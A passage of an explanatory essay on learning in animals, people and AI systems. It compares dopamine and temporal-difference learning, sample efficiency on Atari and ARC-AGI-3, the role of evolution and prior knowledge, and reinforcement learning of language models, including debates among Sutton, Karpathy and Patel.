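With gaps of up to ten minutes between pairings, the total time the mice needed to learn hardly changed. Mice given a tenth as many pairings in the same time learned just as much, because they learned ten times as much from each one. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 pairings with one-minute gaps and 3.6 with ten-minute gaps. The rule failed for one-hour gaps, where it predicted that 1.3 pairings would be enough.

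A fixed step size can't produce this. Suppose a mouse starts to lick when its value for the tone reaches half its final level. With a step size of about 0.007, that takes 94 pairings, whether they come a minute apart or ten minutes apart. To get there in 9 pairings, the step size would have to be about 0.074.

Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice that got only six pairings a day, but a minute apart, learned as slowly per pairing as those that got 50, so the advantage of spacing didn't come from the mice being fresher or thirstier. Leaving them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes didn't help either. This counts against one explanation within TD learning, that a long wait without reward lowers the value of the surroundings and so makes the tone a bigger surprise. Extra tones that never led to a reward didn't slow learning, and unannounced chocolate milk slowed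 it only slightly, so how much mice learn from each pairing seems to depend on the time since the last reward of the same kind.

Counterintuitively, mice that received sugar water after only half of the tones needed 45 rewards to learn, instead of 94. The tones were still a minute apart, so the average time between rewards doubled. These mice heard about as many tones as the original group, so the unrewarded tones did not seem to slow their learning.

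These mice also provided evidence about the error itself. In the three-state chain, V(C) rises before V(A), so an agent should register a missing reward at least as early as it responds to the first cue. In the mice, the dopamine response to the tone came first, after an average of 25 missing rewards, while the dip at a missing reward appeared after an average of 107.

### Learning backwards from the reward

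Burke and colleagues explain their results with a model called ANCCR, short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". A TD learner uses a cue to predict what will follow. ANCCR waits for the reward and looks back at what came before it. It estimates how often the cue preceded the reward, then works out how often the reward follows the cue by Bayes' rule:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

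Suppose a bell rings ten times an hour, and Phil gets a biscuit after five of the rings and at no other time. The bell preceded every biscuit, so P(cue | reward) is 1. There are half as many biscuits as rings, so the chance of a biscuit after a ring, P(reward | cue), is 1 × 5/10, or one half.

Both parts of this calculation need to cover the same stretch of the past. If the world has changed, combining an hour's record of biscuits with a minute's record of rings would give the wrong answer. The model updates the backward-looking part only when a reward arrives, so for that part to cover about an hour, each reward should count for roughly 1/60 of the estimate if rewards come every minute, and 1/6 if they come every ten minutes. The amount learned from each reward is then proportional to the time between rewards, as in the mice.

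In this model, dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning, rather than that a value estimate was wrong. ANCCR fit Burke and colleagues' data much better than the version of TD learning they tested, which always needed more total time to learn when rewards were further apart. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that the gradual rise in dopamine before a reward depends on the gap between trials. Standard TD models don't predict this dependence either.

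### How defenders of TD learning reply

The TD formula doesn't fix the step size, so one way to defend TD learning is to let the step size grow with the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues tried this, and the fit became almost as good as ANCCR's, though total learning time still rose with the time between rewards. They object that nothing in TD learning explains why the step size should follow that rule, since a TD learner updates at every moment and not only at rewards.

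Replay is another possible answer. A ten-minute gap leaves time for ten times as many replays of the last reward as a one-minute gap, so an agent with a replay buffer would also learn more from each reward when the gaps are longer. Burke and colleagues doubt this explanation because the extra unrewarded tones, which should have competed for replay, made no difference. But they accept that the brain could carry out something like ANCCR through replay that favours rewarded events. Ambrose and colleagues found that reward does increase reverse replay in rats.

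TD's defenders also have evidence against ANCCR. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, taught mice that an odour led to water 75% of the time. Mice that were then given extra water without warning licked less at the odour, and their dopamine response to it shrank. Mice that got the same extra water after a different odour kept licking at the first one as before, and their dopamine response to it fell much less.

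A model that works backward from rewards to the cues before them makes little distinction between the two groups, because the original odour now precedes a smaller share of the water in both. TD learning can distinguish them by the value it assigns to waiting. If water may arrive at any moment, that value is high, so the original odour raises expected value less. If another odour always precedes the extra water, more of the value is assigned to that odour and less to waiting.

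Neither side can fully explain the other's results. Qian and colleagues published before Burke and colleagues and don't address the spacing effect. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, told Mesa that Campbell and colleagues' findings don't completely rule out ANCCR, since it also involves comparing a current value with a previous one. The spacing effect is strong evidence against a fixed step size, but an animal could compute a TD error and adjust how much it learns from it. The late dips are harder to reconcile with TD learning because they concern the error itself.

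### Which connections should change?

Even if dopamine neurons signal a TD error, the brain still has to use it to change particular connections. This is easy in Phil's network for pouring drinks, because updating each weight requires only the broadcast error and that weight's own feature. Something similar may happen in the striatum, where connections seem to have a biological eligibility trace. In 2014 Sho Yagishita and colleagues found that connections there grew when dopamine arrived within about two seconds after they were active, but not later.

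A deep network needs more than this, because the right change for a weight in an early layer depends on all the later weights its signal passes through. Backpropagation, the standard method, calculates that change by sending errors backwards through those same weights. Nobody has found an exact counterpart in the brain, where a connection carries signals in one direction and has no obvious access to the strength of connections further along.

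The brain may need only an approximation of backpropagation. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network could learn to recognise handwritten digits when the errors travelled back through fixed random weights instead of the forward weights. But in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that this method and several other biologically motivated ones did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. The dopamine evidence therefore supports a comparison with reinforcement learning much more than with *deep* reinforcement learning. In Qian and colleagues' study, a neural network trained on TD errors did develop a useful description of the task by itself, but it used backpropagation.

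### More than one learning system

There may also be several dopamine signals. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues found groups of dopamine cells in mice that represented sounds, movements and rewards differently and sent their signals to different parts of the brain. In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024) report that the time horizon for reward varies across the striatum. Campbell and colleagues found the same kind of subtraction in all three parts of the striatum they tested, so the different signals may come from copies of one mechanism with different inputs and settings.

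Some learning also depends on a model of the world. In sensory preconditioning, an animal first experiences stimulus A followed by stimulus B, with no reward. It then learns that B alone leads to a reward. A simple TD learner would still give A a value of 0, because B had no value when it followed A, and A has not appeared since. But according to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, dopamine neurons respond to A when it appears again. The animal must have kept some record that A leads to B, as a Dyna agent does.

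People learn both by strengthening rewarded actions and by using a model of what their actions lead to. In a 2011 study by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, participants chose between two options. Each option usually led to a different pair of further choices, but occasionally led to the other option's pair. If an option led to the pair it rarely leads to, and then to a reward, a learner that only strengthens rewarded actions would pick that option again. A learner with a model would switch, because the other option is more likely to lead back to the rewarded pair. The participants' choices showed a mixture of the two. Habits resemble the simpler kind of learning, since people carry them out with little thought for the result. But someone who finds the kitchen door locked can use what they know of the house to plan another way in without trial and error.

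### What a shared error signal can predict

If animals and artificial agents both learn from TD errors, some predictions about one also apply to the other. Both should show blocking, for example. Both should also come to value early signs of a reward, and may keep valuing them for a while after the reward stops.

These predictions are about when learning happens and in which direction, but what an animal or agent learns also depends on how it represents its situation. Qian and colleagues applied the same TD rule to the same odours and rewards, but varied how the model represented the wait between trials. The response to the first odour stayed the same in both groups when the model did not represent the wait, and fell in both when it timed the wait perfectly. Only models with less precise timing matched the mice, and in the best of these, the estimated probability that the next trial was about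 to start rose gradually.

If the way a learner represents an empty ten-second wait can change what it learns about an odour, a child and a robot with identical error signals could learn very different things in the same kitchen.

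## Why do people need so much less experience?

The child would probably also learn with much less practice than the robot. Researchers have measured this gap mostly with Atari games, because people can play the same games as the agents and an emulator counts every frame.

### From 926 hours to two

DQN practised each of its games for 200 million frames. At 60 frames a second, that is about 926 hours, or more than 38 days without a break. DeepMind compared it with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. Researchers still report scores on a scale based on that comparison:

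score = (agent − random play) / (person − random play)

DQN scored above 75% on 29 of its 49 games, on a scale where random play is 0% and the human tester is 100%. The tester had only two hours of practice, which isn't enough to become an expert. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), human world records average about 1,230 times the two-hour score, although a few games with enormous scores inflate that average.

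Long training is still common. The agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), for example, trained on 200 million frames per game. John Carmack, a games programmer who now runs an AI laboratory, is unimpressed by agents that need a month to learn what a student learns in about an hour. But in *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), he adds that the agent is "like a baby opening its eyes just after birth", and a baby that mastered a game in a month would be remarkable.

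A newer test called Atari 100k allows only 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Agents usually hold each action for four frames, so this comes to 400,000 frames, or 1 hour and 51 minutes of play. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which reached a median score of 109% on this test with a five-hundredth of DQN's experience. Its successor, EfficientZero V2, reached about 129% in 2024, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named it the best agent.

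A high mean score can hide many failures. BBF, an agent that Max Schwarzer and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a mean score of 225% but beats the human score on only 12 of the 26 games, according to *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026).

### What closed the gap

Part of the improvement came from reusing data. DQN updates its network once every four decisions, while BBF makes up to eight updates per decision, or 32 times as many. With so little data, a network can easily fit chance patterns in its experience, so BBF also periodically resets some of its weights and shrinks large ones.

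Bigger networks also helped, but only with such precautions. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) compared BBF, which has about 39 million weights, with a version five times as large. They used fewer updates than BBF's best version and reported the average of the middle half of the scores. BBF scored 84% and the larger network 72%. When they instead trained five ordinary BBF networks and averaged their value estimates, the score rose to 96%, but this took about eight times as much computing time.

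Other agents learn a model of the game. EfficientZero uses its model to search through possible moves before choosing one. DreamerV3 trains on sequences its model generates, much as Sutton's Dyna does. BBF has no such model, but it learns to predict its own internal description of future situations.

Carmack points out that the two-hour test leaves out some difficulties people face. The games respond to the same moves in the same way every time, so an agent can exploit a memorised sequence. The emulator also waits while the agent computes, and some of the most efficient agents are far too slow to play in real time. They need as little game time as a person, but only the person's two hours include thinking time.

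The gap is also still large on some games. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports scores for an agent of the same name. Measured against the human reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), the agent reached over 600% on Boxing, where every punch that lands earns points, but only 14% on Alien and 9% on Amidar, two maze games in which enemies chase the player. The 26 games also exclude those that require the most exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Carmack says agents are still orders of magnitude less efficient than people on these excluded games.

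In Freeway, which looks like one of the easiest games in the test, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and gets a point each time it reaches the other side. The human score is 30, while DreamerV3 scores 0. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) explains that an agent that starts with random moves will almost certainly never cross the whole road within its budget, so it never receives a reward to learn from. A person who sees a chicken on one side of a road immediately guesses that it should cross.

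### How much an agent can learn from a reward

Suppose Phil is in an unfamiliar kitchen with eight closed cupboards, one of which contains the cereal. He needs three bits of information to find it, since three yes-or-no answers can pick out one of eight equally likely cupboards. If he opens one at random and learns only whether it has the cereal, he gains 3 bits if he is right, which happens one time in eight, and about 0.19 bits if he is wrong. He gains about 0.54 bits on average.

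Rare rewards carry even less information. If an agent wins 1% of its games, learning whether it won the latest one provides about 0.08 bits on average, however many moves the game took. The agent has to use that to judge all the moves, most of which may not have affected the result.

While looking for the cereal, Phil may also find glasses in one cupboard and tea in another, which doesn't help him find the cereal but will save him time later. A learner that tries to predict its observations can use this information, because every observation corrects its prediction, with or without a reward. DQN turns each reward into −1, 0 or 1, which carries at most 1.6 bits. Each screen it receives has 84 by 84 points in 256 shades of grey, which could carry up to 56,448 bits. The true amount is far smaller, because most of each screen is predictable from the one before, but it is still usually much more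 than the reward provides. In a 2016 talk, the AI researcher Yann LeCun therefore compared learning by prediction to a cake, and reinforcement learning to the cherry on top.

Nilaksh and colleagues found that learning to predict can help a streaming agent a great deal, but more information isn't always useful. A television showing static produces a huge amount of information, none of it worth learning. An agent can learn exactly how traffic moves in Freeway without having any reason to cross the road. DreamerV3 learns to predict its observations and still scores 0 in that game. Prediction can therefore explain part of how people learn quickly, but people also need good guesses about what is worth trying.

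### What people bring to a new game

In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much these guesses help. They built a simple platform game with ladders and hazards, in which the player had to fetch a key before reaching the goal. People who had never seen it finished in about two minutes. The researchers then replaced the familiar objects with plain coloured blocks, leaving the game's structure the same. People took about twice as long, but a reinforcement learning agent did about as well as before, because it had never known what things like ladders were.

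Other versions made objects blend into the background or gave things that worked the same way different appearances. With all these cues gone, people needed more than 20 minutes. The researchers also changed the physics, for example by making gravity pull in an unusual direction. The most valuable prior knowledge was very general, such as expecting that things that stand out are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Knowing what keys and ladders are for mattered less.

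The agent needed about 4 million actions, or about 37 hours of play, to learn the original game. That is roughly a hundred times as long as people needed to learn the hardest version, so the missing cues explain only part of the gap. Even without those cues, the players knew that a game has a goal, that keys move a character, and that falling into something once is a reason to avoid it.

Pedro Tsividis and colleagues gave this kind of knowledge to a machine. Their 2021 agent, EMPA, is built to assume that a game consists of objects of different types, and that when two objects touch, one of them may, for example, be destroyed, pushed or blocked. EMPA infers which rules best explain what it has observed. It explores by touching things whose effects it hasn't yet learned, and plans by simulating the game with its current rules. On 90 Atari-style games, it learned within minutes of play, about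 as quickly as people did, whereas the standard deep agents in the comparison needed far more experience.

A learner that considers fewer possible rules needs fewer observations to find the right one. If touching an object can have only 16 possible effects and always has the same one, one touch is enough to find out which. A network that starts from pixels must first learn to recognise the object, whereas Tsividis and colleagues gave EMPA the objects and their positions directly. EMPA shows that this kind of knowledge is enough for human-like speed, but not how people acquire it.

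### Counting actions in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games by the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how quickly a player works out new rules. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of available actions, but gets no instructions and has to discover the goal as well as the rules. According to Chollet (2026), the games require only "core knowledge", meaning basic ideas about things like objects and space, so knowing what keys and ladders are for gives no advantage.

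The benchmark scores an agent by how many actions it takes, not by how long it thinks. On each level, the agent's count is compared with that of the median first-time player who finished the level. According to *Schema* (2026), the penalty for exceeding the median is quadratic, so an agent that takes 40 actions where the median person took 20 gets a quarter of the credit.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. Individual players succeeded in only 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%. The benchmark's standard for each level excludes players who failed it, so the standard for hard levels comes from the better players.

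Every leading AI model scored below 1% in March 2026, but by November several were close to 100%. The scores below come from The Decoder, a technology news site, and its later article *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*; ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*; and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Released or tested, 2026 | Standard setup | Best listed score |
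|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | 0.37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. GPT-6 Astra got its higher score with a setup that also preserves its earlier reasoning. This is arguably closer to a person's situation, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize found that Astra, with this setup, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average.

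The way the games look may account for part of the early gap. *DiG-bench* (2026) made approximate text versions of five of the public games. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level, averaging 29 steps per level compared with 47 for people. Developers also had time to train for this kind of puzzle after the format became public. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than an earlier model when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

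Even so, the later results show that a machine can learn the rules of these games with as little interaction as a person. But these models had already trained on vast amounts of human writing, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count that training or what a participant learned in childhood. The results therefore add to the evidence that prior knowledge makes fast learning possible, but they don't show that an agent starting from random weights could learn as quickly.

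### Zebras and genomes

People learn what keys are for from other people. It is much less clear where they get more basic expectations, such as that the world consists of objects. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, gives evolution most of the credit. Like a gazelle calf, a newborn zebra can soon run after its mother. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, argues that it couldn't possibly learn this from scratch, since a zebra that started with random muscle movements, as an untrained agent does, "wouldn't get very far at all". In Karpathy's view, much of what people call learning is really the brain maturing, and most of the rest is fine adjustment of something evolution had already built. (Karpathy calls training on internet text "our crappy evolution".)

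In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel objected that a genome is far too small to contain a trained brain. He suggested that evolution supplies the algorithm for learning, not the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that DNA can't store the strength of every connection in the brain and must encode some learning algorithms.

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in detail that the genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter carries 2 bits and the whole genome carries about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has around 100 billion neurons, each with at least a thousand connections. It takes about 37 bits to specify which neuron a connection leads to, so a full wiring list would need about 3.7 million billion bits, some 600,000 times as many as the genome.

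Zador thinks most animal behaviour is innate, and that the genome encodes it through compact rules for wiring. For example, a single rule could specify a million connections by joining each cell in one layer to the cell at the same position in the next. In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea by training a small network to generate the weights of a much larger one. The larger network performed well on several tasks before it had any training of its own.

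The genome could also hold almost five copies of the game-playing agent BBF, whose 39 million weights would take up about 156 megabytes at the usual 32 bits each. The genome is too small to hold a complete wiring list for the brain, and most of it doesn't describe the brain, but its size doesn't rule out a lot of useful knowledge.

Zebras may also be a poor guide to humans, who take about a year to walk. In 2012 Karen Adolph and colleagues found that toddlers took an average of 2,368 steps and fell 17 times in an hour of free play, which seems like a lot of practice. But in 2009 Martin Garwicz and colleagues found that the time from conception to walking depends closely on adult brain size across mammals, including humans. Babies may start walking late mainly because they are born at an earlier stage of brain development, and then need practice to walk well.

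The evidence about objects is similarly mixed. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-old babies a rod moving back and forth behind a block. The babies later treated the visible ends as parts of a single rod. Newborns in a 1990 study by Alan Slater and colleagues did not. The older babies could have learned this from experience, or their brains could have matured. Newly hatched chicks can recognise a partly hidden object almost at once, so evolution can supply this kind of knowledge, though it may not do so in humans.

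### Should evolution count as training?

The comparison depends on whether we count the person's experience before the game. A 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has about 117,000 hours of experience, or 126 times as much as DQN gets on one game. By that measure, the person is the slower learner. But in those hours the person also learned to talk, cook and cross roads, and that experience helps with every new game. DQN starts again with each game, so it would need about 45,000 hours to learn all 49 of its games.

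The hundreds of millions of years since the first animals shouldn't be added to the time a person spends learning, because an hour of an ancestor's life can't count the same as an hour of practice. A zebra doesn't inherit what its mother learned about lions. Natural selection makes use of very little of any one life, and the genome limits how much can accumulate over generations. Evolution also differs from practice in that it shapes the brain that does the learning.

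A comparison that counts evolution as part of human experience should also count researchers' work as part of an agent's. Schwarzer and colleagues built BBF from techniques that other groups had developed and tested over years, often on the same Atari games. BBF's 1 hour and 51 minutes of play does not include those earlier tests.

The hours an agent spends on a new game are the right measure of how quickly it masters that game, regardless of its prior knowledge, but a poor measure of how good its learning rule is, because that knowledge affects them so much. No person starts from random weights, so a person who learns Freeway in a few minutes doesn't show that any learning rule could do the same from random weights.

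## Does the comparison apply to systems that start from human text?

Before applying reinforcement learning to large language models, developers pretrain them to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of mostly human-made text. Reinforcement learning therefore starts from pretrained weights rather than random ones. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes it as one of several ways to "elicit the latent capabilities" of the pretrained model.

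### Scoring a group of answers

When a language model is the agent, each action is a token and the situation is all the text so far. In a common form of training, the model writes several answers to the same task and a program scores each one, for example by checking a result or running code. For tasks that a program can't check, such as writing a letter, developers often use a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer.

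The advantage of an answer is its score minus the group's average. Training makes every token in the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In 2024, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced a widely used version of this method that also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose a model is asked how much flour six people need if a bread recipe for four uses 600 grams. It writes four answers, and only one gives the correct 900 grams. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Suppose also that the correct answer starts with "Divide", which had a probability of 25%, and the wrong ones start with "Add", which had 75%. With the softmax rule from earlier and a step size of 0.5, the four updates together raise the probability of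 "Divide" to about 41%.

A real answer may run to thousands of tokens, all of which share one advantage. If the model followed a wrong approach for a page before it found the right one, training strengthens the wrong approach too. This is the same problem as Phil's humming while he pours the milk, and it has the same solution. Over many answers, useful steps turn up in successes more often than useless ones do.

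If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. With a success rate of 1%, about 4% of groups contain a correct answer. A network that picked at random from 50,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy recalls having this problem at OpenAI with an agent that operated web pages with a mouse and keyboard. It hardly ever reached a reward by clicking and typing at random. Developers now train such agents by starting from a language model.

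### How this differs from a stream

Each task is a separate episode, and the model carries nothing from one to the next except the changes to its weights. It also starts the flour question four times from the same state. Phil couldn't do that, because he would remember his first answer while he worked on his second. Developers can run thousands of copies of the model at once and combine what they learn in one update.

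The group method has no value function, and so no TD error. It waits for the final score, as REINFORCE does. The dopamine evidence therefore lends little support to a comparison between people and language models trained in this way. (Some developers do train a critic or score individual steps.)

A model's weights usually stay fixed after release. Javed said in the Sequoia Capital podcast that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, but that he disagrees with stopping there. He gave Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit in the programming tool Cursor, as an exception, and thought that Cursor's coding model Composer was another. Cursor reported in September 2025 that it took one and a half to two hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next update. In one scheme it described, Tab gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected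 one and 0 for making no suggestion. The average reward for a suggestion is then the chance of acceptance minus 0.25, so Tab should make a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%.

Tab learns from the consequences of its actions while people use it, so it is much closer to Sutton's picture than a frozen model is. But each update pools data from many users. Javed points out that a programmer who wants to teach Tab something specific has to compete with everyone else's preferences. Cursor needs these large batches to limit catastrophic forgetting.

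### Does a language model have anything to be right about?

Sutton's criticism would apply even if the weights kept changing. He told Patel that prior knowledge is a guess about the truth, so the idea makes sense only if something can show whether the guess is right. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that gets reward. A language model learns what a person would say, and according to Sutton, nothing in an ordinary conversation shows whether its response was right. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction doesn't affect the tokens that arrive.

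Patel replied that imitation gives a model reasonable first attempts, which reinforcement learning can then improve. The flour example supports him. When a program checks the answers, there is a standard for what is right, so the model's success rate before reinforcement learning measures how good its prior knowledge was. Sutton's objection is stronger for pretraining alone and for conversations after release than for the training in between.

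When Patel mentioned a model that had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he said mathematics is more like planning with known rules, whereas in the physical world an agent has to learn what its actions do.

Sutton also said that a language model won't change when something unexpected happens. Patel answered that a model working on a problem often detects that its approach has failed and starts again. Both are right, because the model's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same, as Phil's behaviour did when he kept his toaster estimates in a notebook.

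Sutton's other argument comes from the history of AI. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be a mistake, but that in practice researchers become attached to it and others overtake them. He counts language models as an example of both sides, because they use huge amounts of computation to absorb human knowledge. This history is a reason for caution, but it can't show that starting from human text will fail.

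Karpathy doesn't think developers should try to copy animals. Nobody knows how to repeat evolution for a machine, so he sees pretraining as a crude but practical substitute. The results, he says, are more like "ghosts" than animals, because they come from imitating what people have put on the internet. He also doubts that people use reinforcement learning for much beyond motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop. If he is right, a model that learns mathematics from rewards learns it in a way that people mostly don't.

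Patel's point that evolution supplies a learning algorithm, not knowledge, seems to count against this substitution. But Karpathy thinks pretraining supplies both. To predict text well, a network has to learn facts, but it also develops general procedures for spotting and continuing patterns. He suspects models rely too much on the facts, and would like to remove some of them and keep the procedures.

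### What children copy

Sutton denied that imitation is a basic form of animal learning, and asked Patel what babies imitate in their first six months. The evidence that babies imitate in their first weeks is weak. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old stuck out their tongues after an adult did. But in 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies repeatedly between the ages of one and nine weeks, and found they were no more likely to make a gesture after seeing it than after seeing something else. Meltzoff and others dispute that study's methods.

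Older children copy a lot, sometimes more than is useful. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstration included poking the stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing. When the box was transparent and this step was visibly pointless, the chimpanzees mostly left it out, but the children kept doing it.

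Such copying can help people improve things they don't understand, as Henrich argued about Arctic hunting. In a 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, people took turns adjusting the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each person saw the previous person's last two designs and then had five attempts. The wheels got faster over a chain of five people, but the participants' understanding of why did not improve. They started from other people's results and continued by trial and error, much as Patel suggests for machines.

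Sutton also makes a narrower claim, that nobody shows a child which muscles to move. A child who hears that the capital of France is Paris still has to work out how to say the words. Javed adds that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out. Pretraining does differ in this respect. The model reads the same tokens that it will later produce, so the text shows it exactly what to output.

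Songbirds show how a learner can combine copying with trial and error. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song, then practises for weeks until its own song is similar. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues played distorted sounds to zebra finches while the birds sang some of their notes. Dopamine neurons fired less after a distorted note, and more when a note that the researchers often distorted sounded normal. The bird seems to get its target from another bird and then use something like a reward prediction error to reach it.

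Sutton is therefore right that this isn't supervised learning in the strict sense, but he underestimates how much animals learn from each other. Even squirrels, his favourite example, can learn by watching. Weigl and Hanson reported in 1980 that red squirrels opened hickory nuts more efficiently after watching an experienced squirrel than when they learned alone. But watching may only have drawn their attention to the nuts, rather than shown them how to open one.

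### Does human text set a ceiling?

Sutton said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that the internet is finite and that relying on it will eventually hold systems back. The mathematical results of late 2026 show that a system that starts from human text can discover things people don't know, so his claim is wrong if it means that such a system can't.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that an internal system had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion by proving that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?* reports that OpenAI set about 10,000 coordinated agents to work on several famous problems, and that they found this proof after 88 hours. Their work is more like that of a large research community than one person's experience. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by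 the same model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with an internal version of the company's Claude model. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations confirmed it the next day. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a letter in which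 Alpöge says he guided the work to a promising comparison with a simpler problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

Human text can contain all the parts of a proof without containing the proof. A thousand known techniques can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and mathematicians have tried only a small fraction of these. Some of the results look like new combinations. Scientific American reports that the key step in one result by OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, announced in October, used many ideas that people had already toyed with. But his first impression was that the full proof was completely different, so recombining familiar ideas may not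 explain every result.

Much less is public about how the companies trained these models. Pachocki's post emphasises pretraining. OpenAI measures how well a model predicts text by its log-perplexity, which falls as the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that come next. On a collection of OpenAI's own code, the model behind the original ChatGPT scored about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%. The first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47%.

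However, the post says that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without improving this score. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the scores hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning. The post doesn't say how much pretraining and reinforcement learning each contributed to the mathematical results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the model had solved more than a hundred open problems after less than a month of training, but doesn't say what that training consisted of.

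The results show that systems that start from human text can make discoveries, but not that human text alone is enough. If reinforcement learning on checked answers was important, the results also support Silver and Sutton's forecast that agents will surpass people by learning from their own attempts. Silver and Sutton's leading example, AlphaProof, also started from human proofs.

The results also don't settle Sutton's claim about the physical world. He had told Patel in 2025, before any of these proofs, that mathematics was a special case. The Decoder reports a related point from Karpathy, that reinforcement learning trains efficiently only where something can verify the result. Few fields have a verifier as reliable as Lean, and a squirrel jumping between branches has to learn from how well it lands.

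### Training as evolution, context as a lifetime

Patel suggested to Karpathy that training a language model could instead be compared to evolution, as a slow process that produces a fast learner. In-context learning, in which a model adapts to its current input while its weights stay the same, would then correspond to what a person learns in a lifetime. On this view, it matters less that training looks nothing like a childhood, because childhood learning would correspond to in-context learning.

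Patel described in-context learning as something other than gradient descent, but Karpathy wasn't so sure. A network can make the same prediction as a step of gradient descent without changing its weights. Suppose the input contains two pairs of numbers, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, followed by a 3. Gradient descent can predict the missing number by fitting the rule y = wx. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.2, one step raises w to 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, so the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. The network can instead multiply each earlier input by the new one, which gives 3 and 6, and use these numbers to set how much each earlier answer counts: 0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 6.

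Attention, the operation that language models use to combine information from different parts of their input, works in a similar way. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified form of it can carry out exactly this kind of step. It is still unclear how far large models learn in context in this way.

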